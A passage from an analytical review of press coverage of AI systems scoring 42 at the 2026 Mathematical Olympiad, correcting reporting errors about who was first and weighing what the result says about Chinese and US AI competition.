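NDTV added a short summary above the AFP article, and the summary's first line wrongly dates the perfect score to the 2024 Olympiad. The article itself gives the right year and says that Google reached only silver level in 2024. According to a note at the end, NDTV's staff changed only the headline, so it is unclear who or what wrote the summary.

AFP made a more important mistake when it described Huawei and Xiaohongshu as the first AI laboratories to announce their scores. Axiom Math had posted six solutions about four days before Huawei's announcement, and AFP's report later names it among the developers whose systems scored 42 in Das's test. AFP's statement would be correct if it referred only to officially graded scores.

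The organisers set the gold cutoff so that roughly one contestant in twelve gets gold, however hard the problems are. 中华网 noted that the cutoff had fallen from 35 to 29 and concluded that gold had become harder to win, but a lower cutoff does not make the medal scarcer. It is a sign of harder problems, which makes a score of 42 more impressive.

The most persistent error is treating the model released on 14 August as the system that competed in the Olympiad. 杨's headline says that Xiaohongshu has released dots3-note, which "just" won perfect-score gold the month before. The article says that the released model belongs to the same series as the contest system, but then calls it dots-note-3.0, the contest system's name. 凤凰网's article makes a milder form of the same error. Its headline is about the "first full-score AI", but its text refers to a model from the same series.

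Van Weelie said this claim was widely repeated and needed correcting. The confusion is understandable, because the two names are nearly identical and Xiaohongshu had promised in July to release dots-note-3.0 itself. But someone who downloads the preview because of such a headline may expect it to get full marks at the Olympiad, and nobody has demonstrated that it can.

### Who was first

Three developers have a reasonable claim to have been first, each in a different sense.

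| What came first | Developer | When |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of all six problems posted online | Axiom Math | About 17 July |
| Announcement of an officially graded 42 | Huawei | 21 July, 22:33 |
| Officially graded 42 for a system presented as a large language model | Xiaohongshu | By 22 July, 10:06 |

Axiom Math has the strongest claim to being first based on timing, and Lean verification supports its proofs. But the Olympiad's graders did not mark those proofs, so the company was not first in the sense that Huawei and Xiaohongshu meant.

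Huawei's announcement came about eleven and a half hours before QbitAI's article. The gap is not evidence that either system was better or finished sooner. Both systems entered the same contest and went through the same grading, so the order may reflect only how quickly each company's publicity staff worked.

Huawei and Xiaohongshu can both call themselves first because they word their claims differently. Huawei claimed the first perfect score by an agent, and Xiaohongshu the first by a large language model. The technical difference is small. QbitAI describes Xiaohongshu's entrant as working like an agent, and Huawei's agent very likely contains a language model. Headlines that drop these qualifications and announce the "first AI" with a perfect score are wrong for both companies. Adding the word "official" would make them correct for Huawei but not for Xiaohongshu.

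### Responses from developers

The AFP report quotes nobody from another AI laboratory. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, responded publicly to the scores.

Das, a partner at the US investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the bluntest verdict, writing on LinkedIn that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math." Das was an outsider and based this judgment on models that anyone could pay to use. The same statement from a laboratory that had just lost would have been more surprising and better evidence about the contest's standing.

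In 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced their Olympiad scores right after the closing ceremonies, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI researchers such as Sébastien Bubeck celebrated. OpenAI's announcement of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, concerns open research problems instead. OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to publish its results, and set out procedures for correcting and citing the papers. The announcement suggests which mathematical achievements the company wanted to advertise by then, though it was not a reply to the Chinese scores.

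Xiaohongshu soon changed its emphasis too. With the August preview, it released two of its own benchmarks, VibeSearchBench and VibeLifeBench, which test models on long everyday tasks. Van Weelie thinks that when a laboratory releases its own benchmarks, it shows which ability it wants outsiders to judge it on. dots studio's announcement still mentioned the Olympiad result, but ifeng.com noted that it gave more attention to tasks without a standard answer. Yang gave travel planning, weddings and running a shop as examples.

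Huawei told 钟 that it was already testing parts of its contest technology in education and scientific computing. Unnamed industry figures in the same article suggested that the technology could also help verify chip designs and develop drugs. The article reports no results to support either claim, and 钟 says the main remaining challenge is moving from contest problems to open-ended ones.

### Responses from mathematicians and students

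The most detailed praise came from two former contestants. 刘涵祚, who has won gold twice at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, told QbitAI that Xiaohongshu's proof of Problem 3 was compact and natural, and among the more elegant even by IMO standards. 汪千桐, who has won gold there once, considered the usual solution clever already, but thought the model had gone straight to the hardest part. In 汪's opinion, each step looks obvious afterwards, but a human contestant would struggle to think of starting that way.

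This is useful evidence against the view that AI systems win at contests only by working through endless cases. But it covers a single proof, and Xiaohongshu chose which one to publish. QbitAI went further and suggested that the model's limit might be far above a perfect score. That is possible, but a capped score can't establish it, and the elegance of one proof is weak evidence for it.

QbitAI also argued that full marks on six different problems prove the system is stable and did not depend on one lucky idea. The result does rule out a single lucky idea, but one perfect score is weak evidence of reliability.

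Objections that sragavan99 raised in 2025 also apply to the new scores. The exam changes so much each year, sragavan99 wrote, that comparing AI models fairly over time is practically impossible. O'Sullivan nevertheless treats the rise from 28 points in 2024 to 35 and then 42 as a measure of the speed of progress. The progress was certainly real, but the seven-point steps depend partly on which problems the organisers chose. A system that missed only the hardest problem in 2025 could have scored 42 in 2026 without improving, if it happened to find the new problems easier. sragavan99 proposed that an independent arbiter set and publish the conditions for every AI entrant, but nobody is known to have done this in 2026.

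In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt called an AI gold medal immensely impressive but answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years and demands long-term planning and consistency.

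Sixteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Litt had allowed for this, adding that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear or might already have disappeared. The episode counts against using the Olympiad to forecast research ability. A score of 35 in 2025 was little indication of the research that followed, and a laboratory that scored 42 in 2026 might have great research results or none.

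By then, many mathematicians had turned their attention to how AI companies treat open problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued that the companies harm mathematics when they use famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but regarded a solution as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They were writing about famous research problems, not the Olympiad, but their reasoning would apply even more strongly to contests, because the people who set an Olympiad problem already know how to solve it.

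In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a New York high school student involved in olympiads, reports that AI has changed the way many students study but has hardly affected their results in supervised contests. Results did change in Canada's Repêchage, a take-home test that could lead to a place in the country's IMO team. For the first time, students needed a perfect score to advance, and the organisers abolished the test over concerns about cheating.

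Bradford also rejects the argument that contest problems are trivial for AI because setters design them for school techniques. After inventing a problem and solving it in about forty minutes, Bradford gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes. But Bradford thinks solving is only part of what the olympiad community does. In Bradford's experience, AI's ability to solve problems translates poorly into writing good new ones, and AI cannot replace a group of ambitious students.

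### Three conclusions about China

O'Sullivan concludes that China has overtaken the West, calling the perfect scores "a sign of a technological overtaking". In O'Sullivan's account, people used to see China as the country that scales up what the US designs, but it now "dictates the pace" on some of the most prestigious scientific tests. O'Sullivan expects this to influence investment, talent and diplomacy.

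O'Sullivan undercuts much of this argument in the same article, writing that one benchmark does not prove that Chinese AI is better overall and does not measure reliability, hardware, security or everyday usefulness. The remaining claim, that China leads at the Olympiad itself, depends on omitting the US models that also scored 42 in July. With them included, the scores support at most parity on these six problems.

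Chinese articles in the sample make bolder claims about the companies than about China. They claim world firsts for Huawei or Xiaohongshu, but 钟 attributes the result only to China's sustained investment in AI, and 中华网 describes Xiaohongshu as a new player worth watching. QbitAI calls contests the threshold a model must cross before it can do research, and mentions that an American model, Claude Fable 5, had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that same week.

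Das and Bradford think instead that the contest no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Bradford sees "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO", meaning that it can produce 7-point solutions to most or all of the questions. On this view, China's score of 42 is real but is weak evidence of who leads, since several developers reached the same maximum within days.

The best argument for keeping the contest came from an unnamed researcher at a leading model developer, who told QbitAI that anything on the internet soon ends up in training data, so a fair test of intelligence has to use unpublished problems, and the IMO supplies six every year. New questions guard well against memorisation, but they don't solve Das's problem, because they can't rank systems that answer all of them. The contest can still show whether a new developer has reached the level of July 2026, which is roughly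 what it did for Xiaohongshu.

A third group sees Chinese developers following closely and competing on price. 凤凰网 makes this case by contrasting dots3-note preview with much larger models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. It likens the larger models to a garden parasol, which covers more ground, and the preview to a folding umbrella that people actually carry. It argues that what matters now is who can complete a task most cheaply, not who can answer a hard question. It says the preview does the same work as the larger models for a fraction of the cost, but gives no prices.

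*Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) offers better evidence for a similar view, though it draws on model releases rather than the Olympiad. Lambert had expected rising training costs to leave only a few developers competing. Instead, more companies were training strong models, and the Chinese laboratories kept up a steady pace. One day after OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80%, DeepSeek released an update to V4 Flash that offered a better combination of price and performance.

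Two other items on their list concern how much Chinese developers still depend on the US. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Brand and Lambert call it the first serious model from a company other than Huawei to be trained only on Chinese chips. Tencent's Hy3 solved a 50-year-old mathematical problem, but it did so in a special harness that used OpenAI's Sol as the judge, and Brand and Lambert are unsure how much the judge contributed.

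They also note that the cheaper models are not fully open. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies to sign a commercial agreement before offering the model to customers. They cite Kevin Xu and Graham Webster, who argue that such contracts would make it easier for US officials to restrict Chinese models than if the models were free to download.

The evidence that Chinese models compete closely with American ones is stronger than the evidence that they are cheap. Kimi K3 cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests on the Olympiad problems with published prices, and nobody outside Huawei and Xiaohongshu knows whether those companies' perfect scores were cheap to achieve.
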